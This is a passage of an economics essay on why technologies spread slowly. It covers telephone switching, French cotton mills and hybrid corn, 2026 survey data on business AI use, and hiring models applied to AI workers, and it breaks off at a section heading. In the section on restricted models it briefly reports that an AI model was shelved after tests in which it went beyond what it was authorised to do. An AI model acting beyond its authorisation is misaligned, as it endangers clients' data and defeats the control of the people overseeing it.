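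AT&T may have automated slowly because it was a regulated monopoly without competitors. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that regulation encouraged investment in equipment, because AT&T could use the expense to justify higher prices. They also note that Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate its exchanges, and Australia from 1912 to 1991, under different rules. But state-owned postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so these examples provide little evidence about how competition would have affected the pace.

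Feigenbaum and Gross think competition would more likely have slowed automation, because each company would have had fewer customers over whom to spread the cost. Some evidence points the other way. A handful of independent telephone companies adopted Strowger's switch well before AT&T, especially in rural areas where it was hard to staff a switchboard day and night. AT&T considered the switch inadequate, but it was evidently good enough for small companies that otherwise couldn't offer service at night.

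### Cotton spinning in France

In the AT&T case, it is hard to separate learning to reorganise from waiting for a better machine. *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) examines a setting where the two are easier to separate. Until the late eighteenth century, most spinners were women who worked at home and made one thread at a time. New British machines could spin many threads at once. By one estimate, the first of them tripled a worker's output. But the machines usually ran on water power and needed close supervision, so spinning had to move into factories.

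French mill owners could buy the machines from French makers, but nobody could tell them how best to run a cotton mill. They had to decide how to arrange the machines so that cotton moved smoothly from one to the next, how to carry power to every floor, and how to stop vibrations from damaging the walls. They also had to find a new way to pay people, because home spinners had earned a fixed amount per piece, but in a mill the speed of the whole line determined how much each worker produced. Experience of the old trade was little help, and most of the early owners whose backgrounds we know were traders, bankers or commercial employees.

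Juhász and colleagues used French government surveys that covered 340 cotton mills in 1806 and 528 around 1840. They compared them with metalworks and paper mills, which were also adopting new technology but had gathered workers in one place for centuries. If cotton mills had to learn how to organise a factory, their productivity should have followed a different pattern from that of the other two industries.

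The productivity gap between cotton mills narrowed in the early nineteenth century. In 1806, a mill at the 90th percentile produced 8.7 times as much per worker as one at the 10th percentile. By 1840 the ratio had fallen to 3.2. Productivity grew by 3.9% a year at the bottom of the range and 1.0% at the top, whereas in paper and metal it grew throughout the range. Average productivity in cotton rose by 82% over the period, and all of that growth came after the mills had mechanised.

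Most of the improvement came from bad mills closing and better ones opening. Only about 5% of the cotton mills from 1806 survived until 1840, compared with 12% of paper mills (over a longer period) and 38% of metalworks. In 1806, cotton mills younger than the median age of three years were 58% more productive than older ones, and the gap stayed similar after Juhász and colleagues controlled for size and type of machine. If the main difficulty had been learning to operate the machines, the older mills should have been more productive, since they had more practice.

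Floor plans of 59 mills support this explanation. The mills built before 1820 had one to seven storeys and ranged in shape from long and narrow to square. Later owners mostly settled on a moderately rectangular building with about three storeys. They seem to have copied what worked, because mills close to a highly productive mill were more productive themselves in 1806. By 1840 this effect had almost disappeared.

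The study's main limitation is that it measures how well mills used the machines, not how quickly they adopted them. Every mill in the surveys had already mechanised. Low productivity in the first mills would have given other investors a reason to wait, but there is no evidence in the study that any of them waited. The study is better evidence for why a technology can be in use for decades before it raises output much.

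The pattern is also weaker when Juhász and colleagues compare mills only within the same region. Productivity then grew almost twice as fast at the bottom of the productivity distribution as at the top, instead of about four times as fast. The floor plans probably over-represent large and successful mills, although that should make early experimentation look less varied than it was. Overall, the evidence that owners had to learn by trial and error is strong, because several independent measurements agree and the comparison industries don't show the pattern.

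### Hybrid corn

Farmers who bought hybrid corn seed had little to reorganise, since they could plant it in the same fields with much the same methods and expect a larger harvest. The seed also spread quickly. Manuelli and Seshadri calculate from Griliches's estimates that its use rose from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in 4 to 12 years, depending on the area. This corresponds to a k of about 1.1 to 0.37 in the logistic curve, compared with about 0.15 for electric motors in American factories.

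Griliches's curves for states and smaller crop districts accounted for 98% or more of the variation. He traced the differences in their starting dates largely to supply. A hybrid that did well in one area could be unsuitable for another, so farmers had to wait for breeders to develop seed for their area and for companies to start selling it there. An accounting firm in Portugal would face a similar wait if the only good AI agent handled only American tax law.

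Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid corn and the economics of innovation*, concluded that once suitable seed was on sale, how many farmers used it and how fast they switched differed between areas according to how much they stood to gain. Farmers in areas that adopted late may have had no suitable seed to buy, or less to gain from buying it, so they were not necessarily more conservative than farmers in early areas.

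An S-shaped curve can't by itself prove that profit drove adoption, because word of mouth produces the same shape. Griliches found similar curves for combines, corn pickers and other farm machines, so a good fit is weak evidence of the cause. The evidence for profit comes from differences between areas, but those could also reflect how much farmers had heard about hybrid corn, since seed companies had good reason to enter the most profitable areas first and to advertise most heavily there.

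Looking back on this work, Griliches said that hybrids spread mainly because their yields rose relative to ordinary corn and their price fell. Some of the growth in use that looks like farmers gradually accepting hybrids may therefore have been farmers responding promptly to better and cheaper seed, much as they later did with tractors.

### Which obstacles better technology would have removed

The table sorts the cases by what seems to have held adoption back. AT&T appears twice because the obstacles changed after 1919.

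| Case | Main obstacles | Would a more capable technology have removed them? |
|---|---|---|
| Tractors before 1940 | Early tractors were poor, and low wages kept horses cheap to use | Mostly, since a better tractor would have paid off even at lower wages |
| Steam engines | Coal was expensive in many places | Partly, although a known fuel-saving engine still failed to spread widely |
| AT&T before 1919 | Machines were no better than operators, and the business depended on operators | The first, yes. The second, only if the machine could also do the operators' other work |
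| AT&T after 1919 | Small exchanges saved too little to justify the cost | Yes, if it was also cheaper |
| French cotton mills | Owners didn't know how to organise a factory | No, because a faster machine would still have needed a well-designed mill |
| Hybrid corn | Some areas had no suitable seed, and others gained little from it | Yes |

Poor or expensive technology explains more of these delays than slow organisations do. But economists chose several of the cases because they were famously slow or unusually well documented, so we can't infer how common each obstacle is by counting rows in the table. The table also doesn't show how long each obstacle lasted, which we can estimate only for AT&T, and only roughly.

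The AT&T and cotton cases also suggest that the kind of capability a technology has affects how fast it is adopted. AT&T had to replace telephones, directories and billing methods because its switch could do only one part of an operator's job. A machine that could understand a spoken name, write a billing ticket and help a confused caller could have replaced the operator with few other changes. Patel expects an AI with the abilities of a human professional to enter a company in roughly this way. Even with such a machine, AT&T would have needed regulators to approve new prices and would have faced the congressional hearings over lost jobs that dial service provoked.

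Spinning machines were far more productive than the people they replaced, but mill owners still had to reorganise work into factories because the machines worked so differently from a woman with a spinning wheel. An AI agent could fit easily into one part of an accounting firm and force another to reorganise. It might take over a bookkeeper's inbox and software with little effect on anyone else. But if it prepares a tax return in ten minutes instead of three hours, the partners can no longer sensibly charge by the hour, and they have to decide who will check far more returns than they have ever handled.

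## What current data on AI use show

In surveys from 2026, the share of American businesses that use AI ranges from 25% to 86%. Surveys of workers give figures in between, and by one estimate Americans spend only about 5% of their working hours using AI. Most of these numbers can be right at once, because the surveys cover different people and measure different things.

The lowest figure for businesses comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It covers 1.2 million businesses and goes out to 200,000 of them every two weeks, so each business answers once every twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists the results. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* describes the main source for workers, a quarterly online survey by the economists Alexander Bick,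 Adam Blandin and David Deming. The news site TechInformed gives some of that survey's results for early 2026.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveys senior executives about their own firms. A Bulgarian newspaper article, 24 Chasa's *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026), reports the October revision of that study and a Gallup poll of employees. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) summarises a US Chamber of Commerce survey of small businesses, and The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a Goldman Sachs survey of the same group.

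| Who the survey covers | What it measures | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses with employees, to 1 November 2026 | Used AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 25.0% | Kent Applied |
| US small businesses, 2026 | Use AI | 66% | Texas Border Business |
| Graduates of a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses, August 2026 | Use AI | 86% | The Tribune |
| Firms in seven countries, October 2026 revision | Use AI | 78% | 24 Chasa |
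| US employees, May 2026 | Use AI at work | 52% | 24 Chasa |
| US workers, January to February 2026 | Used AI on the job | 43% | TechInformed |
| US workers, January to February 2026 | Share of all work hours spent using AI | 5.2% | TechInformed |

### Why the figures differ

The measured rate of AI use depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then began asking about "any of its business functions", and the share jumped to about 18%. An accounting firm that used a chatbot only to write its newsletter could truthfully have answered no in October and yes in December without changing how it used AI.

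The Bureau changed the question again in October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". In the first survey with the new name, 13.9% of businesses said they did not know whether they used AI, up from 9.6% (IBTimes UK, *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*). Nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise. In the last survey with the old name, covering the two weeks to 4 October, 24.6% of businesses said they used AI.

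The surveys also sample different groups. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its own training programme, who are probably keener on new methods than most business owners. The Chamber of Commerce's 66% is also far above the Census figures of 21% to 24% for firms with fewer than 50 employees.

Managers also seem to leave out AI that their staff use on their own initiative. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of businesses used AI by the Census measure in the winter of 2025–26, and that these businesses employed 32% of workers. But *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of workers said in November that they used generative AI for work. Even if everyone at the 18% of businesses used AI, some of the 41% must have worked at businesses that did not report using it.

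The nine-point gap is approximate, because the Census survey leaves out public bodies and self-employed people, and an online survey may attract people who like technology. Still, the comparison suggests that the Census figure understates how far AI has spread among workers. The figure may be a better guide to how many firms have made AI part of their operations, since a firm can hardly reorganise around a tool that its managers don't know about.

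Counts of ChatGPT's weekly users are even broader, because they include people worldwide who use it for homework, recipes or conversation. They are therefore a poor measure of AI use at work.

### Wide use, few hours

If 43% of workers use AI and it takes up 5.2% of all work hours, the average user spends about 12% of their work hours using it, or roughly five hours in a 40-hour week. Executives use it much less, averaging 1.5 hours a week in the original version of Yotzov and colleagues' study.

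Almost every kind of work has some people who use AI, but very few tasks have a majority who do. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) reports that in over 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five uses AI. The same is true of over 40% of job tasks. AI use reaches half of the workers in only 40% of occupations, and half of the people who do a given task in fewer than 3% of tasks.

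Among the small businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey that used AI, only 18% had fully built it into their core operations. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that the same share used AI agents, and that 73% used free tools or spent less than $100 a month. In the Czech Republic, 31% of firms used AI to produce text, code or speech, but only 17% paid for online generative AI tools, according to Podnikatel.cz's *Zdvojnásobil se počet českých firem, které používají AI*. This free and low-cost use is another reason AI companies' revenue is a poor measure of how many firms use their products.

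McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of respondents who reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

Most firms have not yet noticed much effect from AI. In the Census Bureau's survey last winter, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, and the rest split about evenly between increases and decreases. Yotzov and colleagues found that 89% of executives saw no effect on labour productivity over three years. In the October revision, executives put the effect at 0.2% a year.

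### Comparison with the computer and the internet

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) compares AI with the personal computer and the internet by counting the people who used each one at all, starting from its first mass-market product. By that measure, AI spread at work about as fast as the personal computer. When use at home is included, it spread faster than either the computer or the internet. By late 2024, 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used AI, and a year later 54.6% did, according to *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025).

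It is a little surprising that AI spread no faster at work than computers did, since most people could use ChatGPT for free on a device they already owned. Access to equipment may never have been the main obstacle at work. That would fit Jovanovic and Rousseau's suggestion that households adopted computers slowly because they had to learn to use them. Alternatively, early AI models may have been less useful at work than early computers were.

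Census figures show that the share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. If every business eventually uses AI, that rise implies a k of roughly 0.5 in the logistic curve, and adoption would take just under nine years to go from 10% to 90%. If only half ever do, k would be about 0.7. Both values are much higher than the 0.15 for electric motors in American factories, but the electric motor figure is based on the share of power that motors supplied, while a business counts as an AI user even if it used a chatbot only once in two weeks.

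The share of work hours involving AI is a better match for horsepower. It was 5.2% in early 2026, compared with an estimate of 3.35% for 2024 in Karger and colleagues' survey, an increase of one or two percentage points a year.

### Who uses AI, and why others don't

Large firms are the most likely to use AI. In the six Census surveys to early October 2026, an average of 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four. The rate was slightly higher among these smallest firms than among those with five to nineteen employees. Part of the large firms' lead comes from size alone, because a company with a marketing department, a legal team and a call centre has more places where somebody might use AI.

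AI use is much more common in information, professional services, education and finance than in agriculture, transport and construction, according to national data in the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. We would expect this if AI's capabilities determined how fast it spread, since chatbots can't do manual work such as bricklaying. But AI use also varies widely within industries. In health care, nursing and residential care homes use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services.

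AI use at work varies between countries, even though firms in most of them can buy the same models. In 2025, about 15% of people in the European Union used AI for work, compared with 8.4% in Bulgaria. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that differences in workers and in the mix of firms account for an important part of the gaps between the United States and Europe and within Europe. They also found that adoption was closely related to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage AI use.

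According to OECD figures reported in Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026), 20.3% of firms in the organisation's mostly rich member countries used AI in 2025, and 54.6% used cloud computing, an older technology. Cloud computing is known to work, so the 45% of firms without it either had no use for it or had not got round to adopting it. AI use could stay below 100% for the same reasons, however good AI becomes.

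The reasons non-users give are hard to interpret. In the Census Bureau's first set of detailed AI questions, in the winter of 2023–24, the most common reason was that AI did not apply to the business. An owner who says this may have tried the AI of the time and found it useless, or may never have looked. The St. Louis Fed found that most occupations include some people who use AI, which suggests that many of these owners were wrong, or would be wrong now. In the Goldman Sachs survey, a lack of technical expertise held rural owners back from deeper use. That looks like slow diffusion, although an AI that could set itself up would need less expertise from its buyer.

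### Same model, different use

If limited capability were the only thing holding back AI use, firms that do the same work and can buy the same model should use it to a similar extent. Comparing banks with builders is a poor test of this, because a model may do one industry's work well and the other's badly.

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that some people consistently use AI for more tasks than others who do similar work. Measures of "exposure", which rate how suitable a job's tasks are for AI, explained only about half of the variation between workers. Slow diffusion can't account for all of the other half, because exposure scores are crude and two bookkeepers may have very different clients. But it is hard to see how limits on what AI can do would, on their own, make some people consistently use it more than others in similar work.

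The best test comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studied 802 developers at a single mid-sized software firm that paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told staff to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (bundles of code changes that developers submit for colleagues to check). Everyone had access to the same tools and faced the same target.

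At one company, 113 of the 564 developers with enough data never used either of its two main AI tools. The number who resisted AI is probably lower. The data on developers start in January 2024, but the records of tool use start in February 2025, so some of the 113 may have left before the tools arrived. Others may have used tools whose use was not recorded. Among adopters, the heaviest users pulled far ahead of the rest in output, though they may have used AI more because they had more to do.

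The same study also has evidence for the other side. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in parts of the code created since 2022, but by only 12% in older parts, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. The developers had the same tools in both cases, so their willingness to use AI can't easily explain the difference. Patel would expect this, because knowledge about old code is often in people's heads. The researchers caution that the newer code also uses more modern technology, which AI may handle better.

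### Whether use stalls between releases

AI use in the Census series rose by about 0.3 points per survey between November 2025 and October 2026. If a lack of capability were holding it back, use would also have leveled off between model releases and jumped after them, but the series shows no such pattern. The longest spell without a new high lasted eight weeks, from late January to late March. Midway through it, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which was then widely seen as a large advance in coding.

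Businesses can also predict their own AI use fairly well. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's account of a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper. In 2023, businesses had overestimated their future use. The recent accuracy suggests that firms adopt AI on their own schedule, though they may have planned for better models.

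This evidence against the capability explanation is weaker than it looks. AI companies release models so often that there are hardly any periods without a release to examine. A yes-or-no question about AI use would also fail to detect the increase if a firm suddenly went from one chatbot to a hundred agents.

Coding data are more detailed, and they do show a jump after new releases. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They looked separately at people who had adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. Among these early adopters, the tool's effect on output fell and then settled while Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, and rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Demirer and colleagues also cite a study of Cursor,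 another coding tool, which found that users sent its agent 44% more messages per week after two major releases in late 2025.

GitHub Copilot, an older tool, provides a contrast. At first it only suggested how to finish a line of code, and it kept the same underlying model throughout the second half of 2022. Its effect on the number of commits, which are saved sets of code changes, fell from 61% in the first ten weeks to 36% after five months. This is close to the fixed-model test in the argument with Patel, though it lasted only months and followed people who had already adopted the tool. Their output did not keep rising as they gained experience. But using a tool that finishes lines of code requires little new skill or reorganisation, so they may have had little to learn.

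He and colleagues were more cautious about what caused the gains they found. Developers at their company produced about 1.5 times their earlier output after three months and twice their earlier output after nine, and the gains rose in step with their cumulative use of AI. He and colleagues tried to measure the effect of three model releases, but a fake release they tested in August 2025, when no model launched, appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Their method was evidently picking up the general rise in use, so it can't show whether experience or better models produced the gains.

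The jump in Demirer and colleagues' data is the best evidence that model releases matter, but the data cover about a month after Opus 4.5's release. The comparison group is similar developers from exactly a year earlier, so any other change in late 2025 could have contributed to the jump.

Surveys and usage records don't show what a firm would have done with a better model, or with more help using the one it had. Early adopters are also unusual. At the company He and colleagues studied, they were already far more productive than their coworkers before they used AI. A convincing test would randomly assign some firms to get better models and others to get help with reorganisation, then compare how much each group used AI.

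### What happens after developers adopt AI

The company that He and colleagues studied reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. In the researchers' preferred estimate, AI accounts for only part of this increase, raising output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

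Code review became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company responded mainly by letting AI do the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Developers did not have to undo changes more often, but that is a crude measure of quality, and problems in code can take years to appear.

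Demirer and colleagues found a similar bottleneck on a much larger scale. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from line completion to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits. But they worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, which are finished versions that others can install.

To explain this, Demirer and colleagues treat software as a series of stages, each of which combines the output of the previous stage with human work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the amount of human work stays fixed, a standard formula with their estimates is

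output = (0.75 × input^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

where input and output are multiples of their levels before AI. The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25, and 0.75 is the weight on the previous stage. The next table starts with the measured increase in lines of code from Copilot's line completion and applies the formula once for each later stage.

| Stage | Measured increase | Increase from the formula |
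|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | (starting point) |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% |

Demirer and colleagues chose the two parameters to fit these data, so the close match is expected. The formula is more useful for showing how strict the limit is, since even an infinite amount of free code would raise output at the next stage by only 59%.

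Better AI can move this bottleneck. Agents that submit pull requests by themselves increased pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%, because they also took over a later stage. Firms can also move the bottleneck by changing their rules, as the company in He and colleagues' study did when it let AI review code. Neither AI capability nor slow organisations therefore fully explains the gap between writing and releasing software.

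Demirer and colleagues found that new apps had become more common in three of four large app marketplaces since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, which may account for much of the benefit.

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimated the effect of AI across all developers, including those who use it only a little. They trained a program to recognise AI-written code in the work of 160,097 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new functions in the programming language Python in the United States, and that this raised the amount of code people contributed by only 3.6%.

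### Models that firms can't buy

Adoption data can only reflect models that firms can buy, and in 2026 AI companies held back some of their strongest ones for safety reasons. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, but the public version refuses advanced requests about hacking and computer security. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities in that field. Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, after tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

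A security firm that would gladly pay for Astra's full abilities has to wait because the supplier restricts access to them. If such restrictions become common, the time between an AI system's first impressive test results and its use in firms will grow, even if firms buy every model on the day it goes on sale. Researchers would then need to measure adoption lags from the date of release to customers.

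GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes went beyond its instructions, so an accounting firm could not safely let it work on clients' files. If capability includes reliability, the model was not yet capable of that work, whatever it scored on other tests.

These restrictions probably had little effect on the adoption figures for 2026. Most firms that don't use AI have never tried the models already on sale for ordinary office work, and few of them were delaying adoption until they could use AI for hacking.

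## Economic models of hiring and how AI staff would change them

Filling a skilled job in Switzerland costs the employer about 16 weeks of the worker's wages, according to *Hiring costs and labor market tightness* (2018). The search for candidates accounts for only 21% of this, and disruption to colleagues who stop their own work to help the newcomer accounts for 26%. The other 53% comes from formal training and the newcomer's low initial output. An AI-staffed firm could avoid some of these costs but would have others that an ordinary employer doesn't.

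Other estimates are of a similar size. Blatter, Muehlemann and Schenker (2012), in *The costs of hiring skilled workers*, found that a hire in Switzerland costs 10 to 17 weeks' wages, depending on the size of the firm. Muehlemann, in *The Structure of Hiring Costs in Germany*, put the German average at more than eight weeks' wages, or €4,700. In both countries, each hire costs more when a firm hires more, so firms that want to grow quickly pay the most per recruit. A German firm that makes 1% more hires spends 1.3% more on hiring, and at that rate doubling its hires would multiply its hiring bill by about 2.5. In Switzerland, one additional hire can cost as much as 24 weeks' wages.

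### Search

Economists model the search for workers as a wait. A firm advertises a job, pays to keep the vacancy open, and has some chance of filling it each month. Le Barbanchon, Ronchi and Sauvagnat (2025), in *Hiring Difficulties and Firm Growth*, use a model of this kind to work out how much a temporary increase in the wait shrinks a firm:

change in staff ≈ −(c / w) × (extra months to fill a job) / (1 − α)

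Here c is the monthly cost of an open vacancy, w is the monthly wage, and α is the percentage by which revenue rises when the firm has 1% more staff. If c is 3% of w and α is 0.7, the firm will employ about 10% fewer people when each job takes a month longer to fill. The effect is larger for specialised jobs, where c is higher because firms hold more interviews and tests.

Le Barbanchon and colleagues studied French vacancies from 2010 to 2017. Bad employers may struggle both to hire and to grow, so a simple comparison of firms could be misleading. To avoid this, the researchers measured how hard it was for nearby firms in other industries to fill the same kinds of jobs. When hiring became easier by one standard deviation, firms employed about 9% more people, and their sales, capital and profits rose by similar proportions. The effects were larger in growing industries and for skilled, non-routine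 mental work such as accounting. Firms with hiring problems also had less capital, so they evidently didn't just replace the missing people with machines, though AI might give them that option.

On average, then, hiring difficulties hold firms back only modestly. A 9% difference in staff is small compared with how much firms usually differ in size. Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Job Vacancies Hurt a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023), an article about the same research, reports that doubling the time it takes to fill a job lowers profits by 3%. Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger found in *The Establishment-Level Behavior of Vacancies and Hiring* that the faster an American employer grows, the faster it fills its vacancies. Fast-growing firms may shorten the wait by paying more, advertising harder or accepting weaker candidates, as French firms did when workers were scarce.

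Once a firm has a suitable AI agent, it can add another by renting more computing power instead of searching again. But avoiding the search alone would save a Swiss employer just over 3 of the 16 weeks' wages it spends on hiring each recruit.

### Screening and the market for lemons

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof explained why markets can work badly when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. Used-car buyers can't easily tell a good car from a bad one, or "lemon", so they offer a price that suits an average car. Owners of good cars think this is too little and don't sell. The cars still for sale are then worse on average, so buyers offer even less and more owners drop out.

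In hiring, the applicant is the seller. Suppose bookkeepers are worth between $40,000 and $100,000 a year to an employer, spread evenly over that range, and each would take a new job for at least 80% of what they are worth. An accounting firm can't tell them apart, so it offers the average, $70,000. Anyone worth more than $87,500 refuses. Those who accept are worth $63,750 on average, so the firm loses money on them. To break even, it has to lower its offer to about $53,300, and then it can't hire anyone worth more than about $66,700. More than half of the bookkeepers turn the job down, although the firm would gladly have hired them at a higher salary if it had known what each was worth.

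Employers use interviews, references and trial periods to reduce this problem, but they have to pay again for every new candidate. They can test an AI model just once. If the accounting firm spends $50,000 checking a model's work on old tax returns and then runs a thousand copies, the test costs $50 per copy. This is why Patel thinks firms could avoid the lemons problem by copying a model they have already vetted.

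Copying removes the uncertainty about how one worker differs from the next. The firm still has to judge the model itself, and the company selling it usually knows more about its weaknesses. Good results in the supplier's own tests can mislead buyers, as they did with Epic's sepsis tool. A supplier might also change a model after a customer has tested it. Part of the lemons problem would therefore move from the job market to the market for AI models. It is probably easier to deal with there, because a few suppliers serve many customers, who can compare experiences.

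When a firm screens people, it also sometimes finds somebody exceptional, which it can't do by copying AI staff. Patel points out that the AI models available at any one time are about equally capable, whereas the best people in knowledge work are worth far more than the average. A firm that rents the same model as its competitors gets no advantage from choosing it well.

### Copies with the same faults

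Suppose a new tax rule affects 1,000 of an accounting firm's clients, and any accountant, human or AI, has a 5% chance of misreading it. If 1,000 human accountants each prepared one return independently, about 50 returns would be wrong, and almost certainly fewer than 100. If copies of one model prepared them all, and either every copy misread the rule or none did, there would be a 95% chance of no errors and a 5% chance of 1,000. The average is 50 in both cases, but 1,000 wrong returns might bankrupt the firm. Real copies don't always give the same answer, so the true risk would be between these two cases.

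Shared faults also make it harder for copies to check one another. If two people each miss 10% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both. If two copies of an AI miss the same 10%, all of those errors get through. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) describes a similar problem. In its model, no firm uses AI both to do a job and to help with the parts that prove too difficult, because the second copy knows nothing that the first doesn't. The accounting firm could use another company's model to check the work, but that model may have been trained on much of the same material.

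The same fault could also affect many firms at once. Ide and Talamàs find that if several AI models need similar amounts of computing power, competition leaves only the best one in use. Every accounting firm in the country might then misread the same rule in the same week. But somebody would probably notice the mistake sooner, and a correction could reach every copy within hours, whereas human accountants would each have to learn of it separately.

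### Onboarding

In the Swiss figures, 79% of the cost of hiring comes from training newcomers and waiting for them to become productive, so copying could save the most there. In *Transformative AI and Firms*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025) compare how people and machines pass on tacit knowledge, the knowledge that its owner can't put into words. People acquire it slowly, through practice, whereas a machine's tacit knowledge is in its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so copying the weights also copies the knowledge.

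Chatterji and colleagues retell a story that shows how slowly people can learn a skill from one another. In 1985, engineers at Matsushita Electric were trying to build a home bread-making machine, but the dough kept baking unevenly. They X-rayed loaves kneaded by hand and by machine but still couldn't see what was wrong. A software developer, Ikuko Tanaka, then spent months as an apprentice to the head baker of an Osaka hotel and noticed that he stretched and twisted the dough in a particular way. She and the engineers needed another year to build this motion into the design, after which every machine could do it.

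An accounting firm could save a lot if one agent learned the job and the firm then copied it. But today's models may not be able to learn the job. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh on slow AI take-off* (2025) quotes Dwarkesh Patel, who spent over a hundred hours on small AI tools for his podcast. He gave the models five out of ten for tasks such as tidying up transcripts, and his main complaint was that they didn't improve over time as a person would. If an agent is still a beginner after six months, its copies will be beginners too. The firm can give every copy written instructions, but these can cover only what its staff know how to explain.

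Agents that could learn at work would create a different problem, because copies with different clients would gradually learn different things. Patel expects AI companies to find ways to merge what the copies learn. He also expects diminishing returns, with the first thousand AI consultants learning a great deal from their work and the next thousand much less.

### Supervision

In 1978, the economist Robert Lucas published a model in which firms have a limited size because a manager's attention has to cover everyone who works there. A simplified version is

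output = talent × staff^γ

where talent is the manager's ability and γ is less than 1. If γ is 0.8, doubling the staff raises output by only 74%. The firm stops growing when one more worker would bring in less than they cost. If the cost of a worker halves and nothing else changes, the most profitable number of workers rises by a factor of 2^(1/(1−γ)), which is 32. Cheap AI staff could therefore make firms much larger even if their managers were no better than before. The actual increase would be smaller if competitors expanded too and drove down prices.

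Ide and Talamàs explain where this limit might come from. In their model, workers attempt jobs and pass on those that they can't finish to an expert, whom they call a solver. If a worker can finish a share z of the jobs alone, and each request for help takes a fraction h of the solver's time, one solver can support

n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

workers. Suppose each AI agent in the accounting firm takes on one large job a week and can finish half of these jobs alone. If each request takes an accountant half a day, or a tenth of her week, she can support 20 agents. If a better model can finish 90% of the jobs alone, she can support 100.

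She is also worth far more to the firm in this role. Suppose she knows enough to finish 90% of the jobs herself. Twenty agents would complete 10 jobs a week without her and 18 with her help. Working alone, she would complete about one. In the model, she earns the full value of the eight extra jobs, because computing power is plentiful compared with the time of people like her. Some firms in the model have no people. They complete only the jobs AI can do unaided, and they make no profit because anyone can rent the same agents.

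These results depend on agents detecting when they need help. If they sometimes hand in wrong answers without detecting the mistakes, the accountant has to check finished jobs as well. If checking takes 4% of her week for each agent, she can support only 1/(0.04 + 0.05), or about 11 agents. Even if the agents never asked for help, she could support only 25, because she would still have to check all their work. Checking has already become the bottleneck in some programming work. A moderately skilled AI model that reliably detects its own mistakes might therefore need less supervision than a more skilled one that doesn't.

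### Dismissal

Employers are more careful about whom they hire when dismissing people is slow or expensive. If the law requires long notice or severance pay, an accounting firm may turn down new clients rather than hire people it might not need next year. The firm could switch off an AI agent as soon as the work ran out. It could also run 500 agents in the tax season and 50 in the summer, or try one on a single task for a week at little risk.

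Other dismissals would be harder. An employer can dismiss one careless bookkeeper and keep everyone else, but a firm that finds a serious fault in its AI model may have to stop all the copies at once. The same would happen if the supplier withdrew the model. The firm would lose most of its workforce in a day, possibly during tax season. It could keep a second model or some extra accountants in reserve, but it would have to pay for them in ordinary years too.

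### How fast a firm could grow

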